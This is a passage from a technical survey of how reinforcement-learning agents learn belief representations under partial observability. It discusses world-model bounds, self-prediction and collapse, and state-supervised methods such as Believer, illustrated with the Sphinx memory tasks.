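ELBO = Σₜ E_q[ log p(oₜ | mₜ, eₜ) − KL( q(eₜ | mₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(eₜ | mₜ) ) ]

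The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the observation well. The KL term measures how much the encoder's distribution after seeing the observation differs from the prior's prediction. If rewards are included, each step also adds the log-probability of the reward.

Suppose the agent asks the sphinx and sees a 2. The prior could at best have given each number a probability of one third, so encoding the 2 in the latent raises the KL term by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The decoder can now reconstruct the number, and the recurrent network can store it in memory.

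Dreamer trains its policy inside the model. Starting from a memory state, it samples latents from the prior instead of the encoder, uses the policy to choose actions from m and e, and predicts the rewards. It can therefore generate long imagined episodes without producing images. When the agent acts in the real environment, the latents come from the encoder again.

### A past the model can't revise

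The RSSM's encoder infers each latent from the past and the current observation. The true posterior also depends on later observations, since these can reveal what was going on earlier. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difference leaves a gap in the bound:

gap = Σₜ E[ KL( q(eₜ | past and present) ‖ p(eₜ | past, present and future) ) ]

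Researchers call this the conditioning gap. A larger encoder can't close it in general, because the encoder lacks the necessary inputs.

Becker and Neumann illustrate the effect with a person who says that a box contains a hamster. You believe them, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. You would reasonably conclude that the person was wrong, but a model that can't revise its earlier belief has to learn that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. In Lying Sphinx, a model that treats the first answer as true might likewise learn that prizes move between boxes.

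They confirmed the effect in a simple simulated system with known noise. A model trained with the RSSM's bound greatly overestimated how randomly the system moved, while a model whose encoder could also use later observations estimated this correctly. These simulations left out the RSSM's deterministic memory, but Lambrechts and colleagues also describe the gap as inherent to the architecture.

When Becker and Neumann closed the gap by adding a network that read each training sequence backwards, agents performed worse. They argue that the exaggerated noise keeps the agent from relying too heavily on an imperfect model. They then built the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), which uses exact updates for bell-curve beliefs and represents uncertainty about its own parameters separately. It matched the RSSM on standard control tasks and did better when moving discs or walls hid parts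 of the image, or when images arrived only every four to eight steps.

The VRKN also reconstructed the hidden parts of the image much more accurately, but its reward in the task with occlusions was only a little higher. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that an encoding can reconstruct a belief well without being a good basis for control.

### One sample is not a belief

The encoder outputs a distribution, but the policy receives a single sample from it. Suppose that in Lying Sphinx the latent stood for the right box, and the agent had heard "box 1" once. Its belief would be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A policy that went to whichever box the sample named would succeed with probability

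(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2

whereas always going to box 1 succeeds two-thirds of the time. A sample also looks the same whether the agent is 67% or 89% sure, so it can't tell the agent whether to ask again.

The policy also receives the memory m, which could encode the exact belief by storing a count of the answers. An RSSM can therefore represent beliefs, but its distribution over latents is not necessarily a belief that the policy can use.

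One response is to give the policy an explicit measure of uncertainty. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) replaces the usual summary in RWKV, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, with a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty. In a small test, the agent had to guess whether a hidden number was −1 or +1 from noisy readings, and could wait for more readings at a small penalty. The noise level varied between episodes, and the agent wasn't told what it was.

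The explicit version averaged a return of 0.919, compared with 0.924 for an ordinary recurrent summary. With more noise than in training, the explicit version scored 0.650 and the recurrent summary 0.643. With three runs of each, these differences are too small to show a benefit. Xiao trained both agents on reward, so the experiment tests how to present a belief to a policy rather than how to learn one by prediction.

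### Why the sphinx's answer has so little effect on the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that predicting observations gives only a weak signal for long-term memory. In Sphinx, knowing the answer helps to predict the next screen or reward only when the agent opens a box, not while it is walking.

The size of this signal is easy to calculate. An agent that has forgotten the answer finds the prize with probability 1/3, so its uncertainty about the reward is

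−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

Remembering the answer can reduce the prediction loss by at most 0.92 bits, once per episode. If the agent asks in only a proportion q of episodes, the average benefit falls to 0.92q bits. A network trained with state labels to predict the right box would incur a loss of 1.58 bits at every step after the answer if it forgot the answer, or about 16 bits over a ten-step walk.

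Meanwhile, the image loss applies at every step. World models often use squared error, and forgetting the answer then adds 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22 to the loss at the end of the episode. Each screen in Sphinx consists of 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 numbers, or 7,680 over forty steps. If these numbers run from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.0054 in each also adds up to about 0.22. Early in training, the model can therefore reduce its loss far more by predicting walls accurately than by remembering the answer.

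The weak signal may only delay learning rather than prevent it. Apart from the sphinx's answers, the screens in Sphinx are predictable, so the image loss should eventually become very small, leaving the reward error as one of the few errors still to reduce.

The experiments fit this milder reading. Without a penalty for asking, the observation-predicting autoencoder came close to the optimum, but with a penalty of 0.2 it did no better than guessing. The penalty doesn't change the images and is easy to predict, so it doesn't make prediction harder. The method probably failed because the agent stopped asking, as recurrent PPO did, which left almost no answers in the data.

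In Cookie, another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear at the end of one of three corridors, and has to remember where it has already looked. The autoencoder did no better than random search. Memory does improve image predictions in this task, because a corridor that was empty a moment ago is probably still empty. A late reward therefore can't fully explain the failure.

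### Does predicting further ahead help?

The model could instead predict, as soon as the agent sees the number, what would happen if the agent walked to box 2 and opened it. The number would then be useful for the prediction immediately, so the training signal wouldn't have to travel back through every step of the walk.

Predicting further ahead helps less than it seems to, because it gives the signal from opening a box a shorter path to the memory without increasing that signal's share of the loss. During training, CPC|Action picks a horizon between 1 and 30 at random for each step. If the model also predicted rewards, each of the last 30 steps before the agent opened a box would have a 1-in-30 chance of being used to predict the reward at that moment. That makes about one such prediction per episode, the same as with one-step prediction. Predicting all 30 horizons at every step would produce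 more of these reward predictions, but it would also increase the number of image predictions in roughly the same proportion.

The agent also has to have opened boxes after asking, because the model can only check predictions for actions that the agent took.

Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024) test the reply most directly in *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*. They trained a sequence model to predict future observations from the history and the upcoming actions, then froze it while PPO trained a policy on its output. They alternated between these phases so that the sequence model could learn from data collected by better policies. The policy's reward signal never changed the representation.

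In one task, the agent sees a stream of playing cards and has to name the suit of the card from k steps earlier. A transformer learned to predict perfectly whether a random guess would be correct, even for k = 64. A GRU struggled once k exceeded 10. In both pure memory tasks, agents with more accurate predictors earned higher returns. Training the whole transformer agent on reward from scratch was much slower.

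On simulated robots with hidden velocities and noisy sensors, the separate predictor also helped. With batches of 30 episodes it did better than end-to-end training, which needed batches of 200 to get close.

In Battleship, Minesweeper and a card-matching game, the predictor could be accurate while the policy barely improved. For the hard version of Minesweeper, Kwon and colleagues trained the predictor on games played by a strong hand-written policy, then froze the predictor. PPO fell short of that policy, and the gap was larger with small batches. On the hardest card-matching game, an agent trained with small batches did no better than random guessing.

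These results show that action-conditioned prediction can train a long memory, but the conditions were favourable. In the card-naming task, the agent finds out at every step whether its guess was right, so forgetting raises the loss immediately. None of the tasks discourages the agent from gathering the information. A comparable test on Sphinx would need a penalty for asking and no feedback until the agent opened a box.

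### Irrelevant noise and competing losses

The image loss can shrink towards zero in plain Sphinx, but not in many other environments. Wang and colleagues also built NoisyTV Sphinx, in which the border of the grid flashes random colours at every step. If each of the 28 border cells were independently red or green with equal probability, even a perfect model's predictions would have 28 bits of uncertainty per step, compared with 0.92 bits per episode for the answer.

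An exact ELBO is the same whether or not the latent encodes this noise. If the latent leaves out the colours, the decoder's error is 28 bits. If the latent encodes them, the decoder makes no error, but the KL term rises by 28 bits. The noise may therefore take up space in the latent that the model could use for something else.

One remedy is to give rewards more weight. *HarmonyDream* (2023) reports that the observation loss can dominate the reward loss in Dreamer, which leads the model to learn false associations between actions, observations and rewards. It adjusts the balance between the two losses automatically during training.

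The adjustment doesn't work everywhere. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) applied a similar scheme to another Dreamer variant. The scheme matched the variant's fixed weights only in the Atari game Pong and did worse in Krull, Boxing and Road Runner. A very small reward loss can receive a huge weight and destabilise training. In a forty-step episode of Sphinx, forgetting the answer adds only 0.0055 to the average squared error per step, so a rule that divided each loss by its size would multiply the reward loss by about 180.

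Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, change the input instead. They hide a random part of each image during training, give the encoder the locations of the missing pixels, and measure reconstruction error only on the visible ones. They do this because when a single image reveals nearly everything, the encoder can rely on that image, and the prior may learn little about how the environment changes.

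To measure the quality of the model alone, they chose actions by searching through its predictions instead of training a policy. Masking improved results on three of four simulated control tasks. It made no difference on the fourth, in which a cart balances a pole that can swing out of view even without masking. The images in these tasks normally show almost the entire state. Masking wouldn't make the sphinx's answer matter any sooner, and it would sometimes hide the answer in the only step where it appears.

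### Where world models succeed

Despite these problems, world models that predict observations are among the most successful methods in reinforcement learning. Becker and Neumann credit the RSSM with matching model-free agents on complex image-based control tasks while using far less experience.

Some of their own results show a benefit from predicting images as well as reward. On the tasks with occlusions, agents whose models predicted only the reward did clearly worse than agents whose models also reconstructed the visible parts of the image. This was an unusually helpful form of image prediction, because the training loss ignored the hidden pixels, and that requires knowing where the occlusions are.

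Success on standard benchmarks is weaker evidence that the models learn beliefs, because many of these tasks are nearly fully observable and nearly deterministic. The agent mostly needs short-term information, such as how fast a joint is moving, which it can infer from a few images. This information also affects the next image, so one-step prediction gives the model a strong signal for learning it.

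### Beliefs inside sequence models

The clearest evidence that learning to predict can produce beliefs comes from transformers trained to predict the next token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data from small hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. Because they knew each hidden Markov model exactly, they could compute the correct belief after every sequence and look for it in the transformer's activations.

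One of their processes repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the current position in the cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. After seeing 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 1 with probability 3/4. The two histories therefore lead to the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it.

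A network that learned only what it needed to predict the next token could treat these two histories alike. Shai and colleagues tested for this with a process that produces two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differ. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

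Shai and colleagues found the full belief only when they combined the activations of all the network's layers. The final layer alone didn't contain it. This fits the chain-rule argument, because the final layer at each position needs only the information that predicts the next token, while earlier layers can pass the rest of the belief to later positions.

Another process has three hidden states, and an ideal observer's beliefs about them form a fractal inside a triangle. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) explains that optimal prediction there requires computing the probability of each hidden state and averaging over the states. Shai and colleagues recovered the fractal from the network's activations with a linear map, and the fractal became clearer as training progressed.

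*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends these findings to existing language models by giving them long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from the models' activations better than control comparisons did. Where the beliefs contained more information than next-token predictions, the activations did too.

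*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines whether networks represent independent parts of a process separately, which can take much less space. A joint belief over ten independent processes with three states each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, while ten separate beliefs need only 30 in total. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found separate beliefs even for processes that influence each other. Replacing one of these beliefs inside the network changed the network's predictions accordingly, which shows that the network uses them.

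A successful probe alone is much weaker evidence. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states, varying how much each token revealed about the state. All predicted almost as well as an ideal observer. A linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, but it did about equally well on a transformer with random weights. A probe given only the last four tokens did as well or better.

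In a process like this, the last few tokens nearly determine the belief, so a probe can compute it from almost any representation that preserves them. Measuring changes in behaviour is a stronger test. Abdullah X swapped activations between sequences and found that the network's predictions shifted more when the swap changed the inferred hidden state. The effect was large when tokens were informative and almost vanished when they weren't.

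Even the stronger findings come from settings that suit prediction. The hidden state repeatedly affects the tokens, so a network that loses track of it soon predicts less accurately. The network also receives its data whatever it does, whereas an agent in Sphinx has to choose to ask.

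## Learning by predicting the agent's own next representation

In NoisyTV Sphinx, the flashing border adds 28 bits of unpredictable colour to every screen, and a model that predicts screens has to account for all of it. An agent can avoid this by predicting its own next representation instead, which contains nothing about the border if the agent's encoder ignores it.

Like observation prediction, self-prediction needs no hidden-state labels. But the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target, so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict without making the representation more useful.

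### The loss and its trivial solution

The encoder φ turns the history h into a representation. A latent transition model g takes this representation and the action a, and predicts the representation of the next history h′. A target encoder φ̄ supplies the value that g should have predicted:

L = E[ ‖g(φ(h), a) − φ̄(h′)‖² ]

In the simplest version, φ̄ is φ itself. A constant encoder then makes the loss zero, even though its output contains no information about where the agent is or what the sphinx answered. Researchers call this failure collapse. It can also be partial, with the representation varying in only a few directions.

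Contrastive methods such as CPC avoid this problem because they require distinguishing real future frames from random ones, which is impossible with a constant representation. Methods that only pull related representations together need another way to avoid it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) places these methods in a separate, non-contrastive class.

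### Blocking the gradient

The usual protection is a stop-gradient, which means that training adjusts φ and g to improve the prediction but treats the target as fixed. The target encoder can be an exact copy of φ (a detached target) or a slowly moving average of φ's past weights. Ni and colleagues moved the average half a percent of the way towards the current weights at each update. A target through which the gradient does flow is called an online target.

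A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Let a single number x summarise the history and x′ the next history. The encoder multiplies them by a weight w, and the transition model multiplies the result by θ. With an online target, the loss is

E[(θwx − wx′)²] = w² · E[(θx − x′)²]

Unless x′ is perfectly predictable, the second factor stays above zero even for the best θ. Training therefore shrinks w towards zero. With a stop-gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

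2θw · E[x(θx − x′)]

This is zero when θ is at its best value, because the errors of a least-squares prediction are uncorrelated with its input. The weight w therefore keeps its initial value.

Ni and colleagues prove a general version for encoders with many features. If W is the matrix of encoder weights, WᵀW never changes during training. The features can rotate together, but they can't shrink or merge. The proof has several assumptions:

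- The encoder is linear and reads a fixed number of recent steps.
- The transition model is linear and deterministic, and is always at its optimum for the current encoder.
- Training moves in infinitely small steps, with no reinforcement learning loss.

The constant encoder still has zero loss under these assumptions. The theorem shows only that training doesn't move towards it from a good starting point. It doesn't show that the surviving features are useful to the agent.

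Ni and colleagues checked the theorem in a small POMDP, a chain of seven states in which the agent can only tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Across 100 runs, the two features of a linear encoder stayed much closer to perpendicular with a stop-gradient than with an online target.

The theory holds only partly for deep networks. On simulated robots with visible states, online targets lowered the return, and with squared error they also reduced the rank of a 50-dimensional representation. When Ni and colleagues used losses based on KL divergence, online targets still lowered the return even though the rank didn't collapse on most tasks, so avoiding collapse does not guarantee good performance. On the partially observable MiniGrid tasks, representations collapsed severely with detached targets in three of 20 tasks but not with moving-average targets, although the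 linear theorem applies equally to both.

*MA-JEPA* (2026), which trains world models for several agents, adds a further safeguard by combining a moving-average target with SIGReg, a loss that regularises the representations.

### How value learning brings reward back in

A representation can avoid collapse and still leave out the sphinx's answer. If it keeps only the agent's position, it varies across histories and predicts its own next value, but the agent can't tell which box is right. Training needs another loss that depends on the answer.

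Ni and colleagues train the encoder with both Q-learning and self-prediction. Just before the agent opens a box, the values of its actions depend on the answer, so the representation must contain it. The representation one step earlier must predict this one, so it must contain the answer too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step of the walk, back to when the agent saw the number, even though the agent only predicts one step ahead each time.

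Since values and self-prediction together determine the expected reward, the agent doesn't need a separate reward predictor. Ni and colleagues show that this still holds approximately when both contain small errors. If every value is within α of the truth and the distribution over the next representation is within δ, the implied reward is wrong by at most

(1 + γ)α + γρδ

where ρ again measures how much errors in the distribution can affect predicted values. With γ = 0.99 and perfect self-prediction, value errors of 0.05 allow a reward error of about 0.1. They also report that an earlier method, DeepMDP, performed about as well on Atari games with or without reward prediction, as the theorem would suggest.

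### What squared error misses

When the future is random, a squared-error loss trains the transition model to predict only the average next representation. Suppose an agent is outside a room with a screen and learned earlier whether the screen works. If the agent enters, a working screen shows it the result of a fair coin flip, and a broken one stays blank. The agent then earns a reward of 1 for naming the result correctly. It can also stay outside for a reward of 0.7. The expected reward for entering is 1 if the screen works and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the agent needs to remember whether the screen works.

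Now suppose the encoder represents heads as +1, tails as −1 and a blank screen as 0. If the transition model predicts m, its expected loss is

- working screen: ½(m − 1)² + ½(m + 1)² = m² + 1
- broken screen: m²

The best prediction is m = 0 in both cases. Self-prediction therefore does not train the encoder to retain whether the screen works, even though one case leads to a coin flip and the other to a certain outcome. Value learning can still distinguish the cases, but only once the agent has learned that entering has a different value in each.

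A longer representation can avoid this failure. If heads, tails and blank each have their own coordinate, the average is (½, ½, 0) for a working screen and (0, 0, 1) for a broken one, which are the probabilities of the three outcomes. But squared error doesn't guarantee that the encoder will give each outcome its own coordinate.

A distributional loss addresses the problem directly by measuring the KL divergence of the transition model's predicted distribution from the target distribution. If the model can assign separate probabilities to the outcomes, it must predict even odds of +1 and −1 in one case and a certain 0 in the other, so the representation has to distinguish the two cases. Ni and colleagues used bell curves, which can show that the result is uncertain but not that its distribution has two peaks. *VJEPA* (2026) develops a probabilistic form of self-prediction that uses neither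 rewards nor reconstructed observations.

Distributional losses haven't always worked better in practice. When Ni and colleagues added random numbers to the robots' observations, squared error and reverse KL both outperformed forward KL, which averages over the target distribution. They suggest that squared error may be easier to learn from. However, this experiment didn't test the situation in the coin example, because the added numbers were independent noise and the agent never had to remember which kind of uncertainty to expect.

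Online targets pose another danger in this example. With a working screen, even the best prediction has a squared error of 1, because the agent can't know the coin in advance. The encoder can remove this error by giving heads and tails the same representation, but then the agent can't name the coin. The sphinx's answer is likewise useful precisely because the agent couldn't predict it. With an online target, the gradient pushes the encoder to discard such information, and a stop-gradient removes this direct pressure.

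### Tests on tasks that need memory

Ni and colleagues use MiniGrid tasks to compare self-prediction with observation prediction and with learning from reward alone. The agent has to cross rooms, avoid lava, and find keys and doors while seeing only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, given as 147 numbers. It earns a higher reward for succeeding faster.

The baseline was R2D2, a Q-learning agent with an LSTM. For each training sample, it replayed 50 steps to restore its memory and then learned from the next ten. Ni and colleagues added either prediction loss to this agent. They also tried phased training, in which the encoder learned from predicting rewards and either observations or its own next representation, and Q-learning didn't update it. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, with at least nine runs per task.

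| Comparison across 20 tasks | Better | Similar | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction against reward alone | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Observation prediction against reward alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Self-prediction, joint against phased training | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Observation prediction, joint against phased training | 7 | 9 | 4 |

Observation prediction also beat self-prediction on seven tasks. Ni and colleagues expected this because the MiniGrid tasks are deterministic and their observations are fairly small and free of distracting noise. Self-prediction has a clearer advantage when much of the observation is irrelevant, as in the noisy robot tests.

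Self-prediction benefits greatly from joint training, which supports the argument about values. In phased training, rewards are zero at almost every step, so a nearly constant encoder does well on both reward prediction and self-prediction. Values can differ many steps before the reward arrives, which gives the encoder more to learn from. Observation prediction needs this less because it already has a target that the encoder can't change.

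These comparisons may slightly favour the prediction losses because Ni and colleagues chose the weight of each loss using two groups of tasks that make up eight of the 20 in the final comparison. The tasks also don't include pixel images.

### Predicting in both directions

Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called Predictions of Bootstrapped Latents, or PBL. It uses one encoder for the history and another for single observations, and trains each to predict the output of the other:

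- In forward prediction, the memory at step t and the next k actions predict the code of the observation at step t + k, for k up to 20.
- In reverse prediction, the code of an observation predicts the agent's memory at the same moment.

Both losses use a stop-gradient on the target. Suppose an agent has to find a key to unlock a door. Every history that ends at the unlocked door includes finding the key, so reverse prediction trains the code for the unlocked door to contain information about the key. Forward prediction then trains earlier memories to predict this code.

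Ni and colleagues show that the two losses together amount to self-prediction if the environment is deterministic and both losses reach zero. Often they cannot both reach zero. During the walk in Sphinx, for example, the screen looks the same whatever the sphinx answered, so the screen's code can predict only the average of the three possible memories.

PBL could also collapse in principle, since two constant encoders would predict each other perfectly, but it didn't in training. Its designers suspect that random starting weights make each encoder's outputs varied enough for the other to learn from them. When they added a fixed random encoding of the observation as a second target, which rules out collapse, performance stayed the same.

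They tested PBL on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks that one agent has to learn together without being told which task it is in. They compared it with reward alone and with several auxiliary losses, including pixel control, which trains the agent to change parts of the image, and Simcore DRAW, which generates future frames. Averaging the final scores with each task capped at human level (100) gives about 82 for PBL, 79 for DRAW, 78 for pixel control and 77 for both CPC and reward alone. The gains varied widely between tasks, as these examples show:

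| Task | Reward alone | Pixel control | DRAW | PBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed large outdoor map | 41.7 | 39.4 | 49.6 | 93.3 |
| Finding goals in a large maze | 77.0 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 90.7 |
| Keys and doors puzzle | 48.6 | 49.2 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Water maze | 42.2 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| Recognising earlier images | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Comparing successive items | 75.6 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
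| Exploiting deferred effects | 36.9 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

The outdoor map accounts for nearly half of PBL's average lead over pixel control. On the three tasks at the bottom of the table, which also require memory, none of the auxiliary losses made a clear difference.

Other tests show that the choice of target matters. PBL improved as it predicted further ahead, though each increase helped less than the last. When Guo and colleagues turned off reverse prediction, so that the targets were random encodings of observations, predicting further ahead did not help.

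They also trained PBL without reinforcement learning, using an agent that moved at random in a small room containing a red cube. A probe located the cube from PBL's memory long after the agent had looked away. The probe did much worse when the memory was trained to predict random codes.

### Newer methods

The RSSM world model already uses a form of self-prediction, because its prior learns to predict the next latent. Its image decoder protects the latents from collapse, but also trains them to represent every visible detail. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) removed the decoder from Dreamer. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, uses a transformer to predict the code of the next image from past latents and actions.

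To prevent collapse, NE-Dreamer combines a stop-gradient with a loss based on correlations. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across a batch of data, between feature i of the predicted code and feature j of the actual one. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is small when the model predicts each feature well, which is impossible for a feature that never varies. The second sum penalizes different features that carry the same information.

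Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four DeepMind Lab tasks that require memory and navigation, with five runs of 50 million steps each. It scored substantially higher than DreamerV3 and two other agents that, like NE-Dreamer, have no decoder, all with the same number of parameters. Almost all of the gain disappeared when NE-Dreamer matched the current image's code instead of predicting the next image's code. Performance also collapsed without the transformer.

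This is strong evidence for predicting codes instead of pixels, but NE-Dreamer is only partly self-predictive. Its target encodes only the next image, not the agent's whole memory, so the target omits any clue that never affects an image. The model also still predicts rewards. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether the method would match image reconstruction on tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

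*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* combines self-prediction with next-token prediction in a method called NextLat. Its transition model takes the current representation and the actual next token and predicts the next representation. Because the actual token is an input, the model doesn't have to average over possible outcomes, such as heads and tails in a coin flip. It learns how to update a belief after an observation, while a separate output predicts the probability of each token. If both predictions are exact, the representation is provably a belief state. The next-token loss also prevents the representation from collapsing, without requiring any reward.

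NextLat's developers trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan. NextLat and an ordinary transformer both proposed a legal next turn every time. When random detours replaced 75% of the models' choices, NextLat still completed a valid route 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95%, so self-prediction isn't the only way to achieve this. However, NextLat's continuations were more consistent across different routes to the same intersection. These models learned from fixed data and didn't have to choose actions that would reveal useful information.

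### When rewards are too rare to anchor the representation

The argument for combining self-prediction with value learning is weaker when rewards are sparse. If an agent has never found a reward, its data are consistent with a value of zero everywhere. A constant encoder then satisfies both losses, and so does one that keeps only the agent's position. Value learning therefore doesn't train the encoder to retain a clue until the agent has already used that clue to find a reward.

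Ni and colleagues report that CRAR, an earlier method with an online target, collapsed when rewards were scarce, so its designers added terms to keep the representations apart. These terms make a representation vary, but not necessarily with the sphinx's answer. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that under sparse rewards a representation tends to capture only what predicts return.

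More frequent rewards may not be enough either. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* analyses tasks using reward machines, small automata that track what the reward depends on. In the MysteryPath task, the agent has to remember a path, but a reward machine with a single state can reproduce the rewards without recording the path. The reward therefore never directly trains the memory the agent needs.

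Self-prediction starts from a memory that can already hold information. Wang, He and Jin found that a recurrent network with random weights can retain a clue for more than a hundred steps. If the target representation contains a trace of the sphinx's answer, the current representation can predict the target better by containing the answer too. A stop-gradient keeps training from lowering the loss by erasing the trace from the target, so the encoder gets a training signal to preserve the answer at every step of the walk, before any reward arrives.

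PBL's red cube result supports this reply, since the memory retained the cube's position without any reward. The MiniGrid results also show that self-prediction can help when reward comes only at the end of an episode. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Its authors conjecture that it preserves information when reward is uninformative, but can interfere when reward already guides learning well.

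However, self-prediction preserves what is predictable, whether or not it is useful. It would give an agent as much reason to retain the colour of a slowly changing lamp as the number of the right box. If the memory is too small for both, only reward or value can determine which to keep. The agent could add observation prediction as an anchor, as NextLat does, but it would then have to model more of the irrelevant detail that self-prediction was meant to avoid.

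Even with a perfect memory for answers, an agent could still fall into the trap of no longer asking the sphinx before it has learned to use what it hears. Self-prediction might help it learn this sooner, which would correspond to a larger k in the simplified model. The Sphinx experiments didn't test a self-prediction loss on its own, so it's unknown whether the loss would speed up learning enough to escape the trap.

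## Training with the hidden state visible

In 2018, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues at DeepMind compared state supervision directly with unsupervised prediction in *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*. They trained agents on two tasks. In MiniPacman, the agent eats food in a 15-by-19 maze while enemies chase it, and it sees only the 5-by-5 patch around itself. In Numpad, a rolling robot has to visit numbered tiles in the right order but knows only part of the sequence. Each correct tile lights up and a wrong one switches them all off, so the robot has to remember which attempts have failed.

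They compared four agents with the same architecture:

- a baseline that learned from reward alone;
- an agent that also learned to predict observations;
- an agent that also learned to predict the true hidden state;
- an agent that could see the hidden state all the time.

State supervision raised the reward significantly, while unsupervised prediction raised it only modestly. Moreno and colleagues therefore described state supervision as an "upper bound" for unsupervised modelling. They also trained a new network to reconstruct the full maze from each MiniPacman agent's memory. The reconstructions were best for the state-supervised agent and worst for the baseline. The state-supervised agent kept track of enemies and of the food it had already eaten.

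In MiniPacman, the unsupervised method reconstructed whole sequences of observations from latents, while in Numpad it predicted only which tiles would be lit at the next step. Each method was tested on a single task, so the results provide little evidence about unsupervised learning in general. The labels also contained some of the designers' knowledge, since the belief network in Numpad output one distribution for each number in the sequence the robot needed to find out.

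The "upper bound" is an observation about these experiments, not a theorem. A full state can contain irrelevant detail, and an agent may learn better from a target that leaves out that detail.

Researchers have since used the hidden state in four main ways: as a prediction target, as an input to the value function, inside a world model, and as the input to an expert that the agent imitates. In each case, the finished policy needs only the history.

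### Predicting the part of the state that matters

Believer, the method that did best on Sphinx, uses the hidden state as a prediction target. Wang and colleagues train it in three phases.

1. **Choose what to predict.** One encoder, φ, reads the hidden state and another, ψ, reads the observation. From both codes and the action, a model predicts the reward and the next pair of codes. A KL penalty on φ alone makes it costly for φ to carry information. Anything that the observation also shows is therefore cheaper to store in ψ. At the end of this phase, Believer discards ψ and keeps φ, which in Sphinx should contain little besides the right box.
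2. **Learn the belief.** A variational autoencoder learns to generate φ(s) from the history. A recurrent network summarises the history, and a decoder combines this summary with a random vector to produce one guess at φ(s). Repeating this with different random vectors gives a set of samples û₁, …, ûₙ that represents the belief.
3. **Learn the policy.** The policy receives the current observation and the samples. It processes each sample separately, averages the results and processes the average again, so the order of the samples doesn't matter. PPO trains the policy on reward, treating the belief as part of the environment.

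An agent that acts at random generates the data for the first two phases. In the third phase, Wang and colleagues keep training the autoencoder on new labelled episodes.

This division suits Sphinx. In the first phase, Believer can learn that the right box matters from any episode in which the agent opens a box, even if it hasn't asked the sphinx. In the second, it can learn what the sphinx's answer means whenever the agent asks, even if the agent doesn't then open a box. An agent that learns from reward alone has to ask, remember the answer and open a box in the same episode before it can learn anything about how to use the answer.

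Wang and colleagues tested Believer on Sphinx, Lying Sphinx, NoisyTV Sphinx, Cookie and Escape Room, with five runs each. In Escape Room, the agent looks for a portal in a large, hazy room where statues point towards it. Believer did best on all five tasks. In Sphinx and Cookie, the only other method to beat a trivial strategy was an asymmetric actor-critic, which also uses the hidden state. In Escape Room, no other method reached the portal consistently, though Wang and colleagues left out the observation-predicting autoencoder there because reconstructing the images took too much computation.

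They also looked at the beliefs directly by retraining Believer on Sphinx with a two-dimensional φ. The samples fell in one of three clusters, one per box, when the agent had heard an answer, and were spread over all three when it hadn't asked.

Their ablations, in which they removed one part of the method at a time, show that the labels alone are not enough:

- **Predicting the raw state image.** Without the first phase, the autoencoder had to generate the whole 8-by-8-by-3 state. The first phase proved critical to success in Sphinx, and it made learning in Cookie much faster.
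- **Ignoring the observation when choosing φ.** This was very harmful in Sphinx but not in Cookie, where φ has to contain much more anyway.
- **Removing the KL penalty.** The penalty was critical in both tasks.

As with observation prediction, the autoencoder can get nearly all of the raw state right without storing the answer. The hidden state became a useful target only after the first phase used rewards to reduce it to the relevant part.

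### Learning the update rule itself

Believer's recurrent network learns how to update a belief from scratch. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to imitate Bayes' rule. Their method, the Wasserstein Belief Updater (WBU), first uses the visible states to learn a model with compact codes for states, including the transition and observation probabilities. These probabilities are enough to compute the exact belief update over codes, but summing over all the codes would take too long. A second network therefore learns to output a close approximation from the old belief, the action and the observation. It can represent distributions with several peaks.

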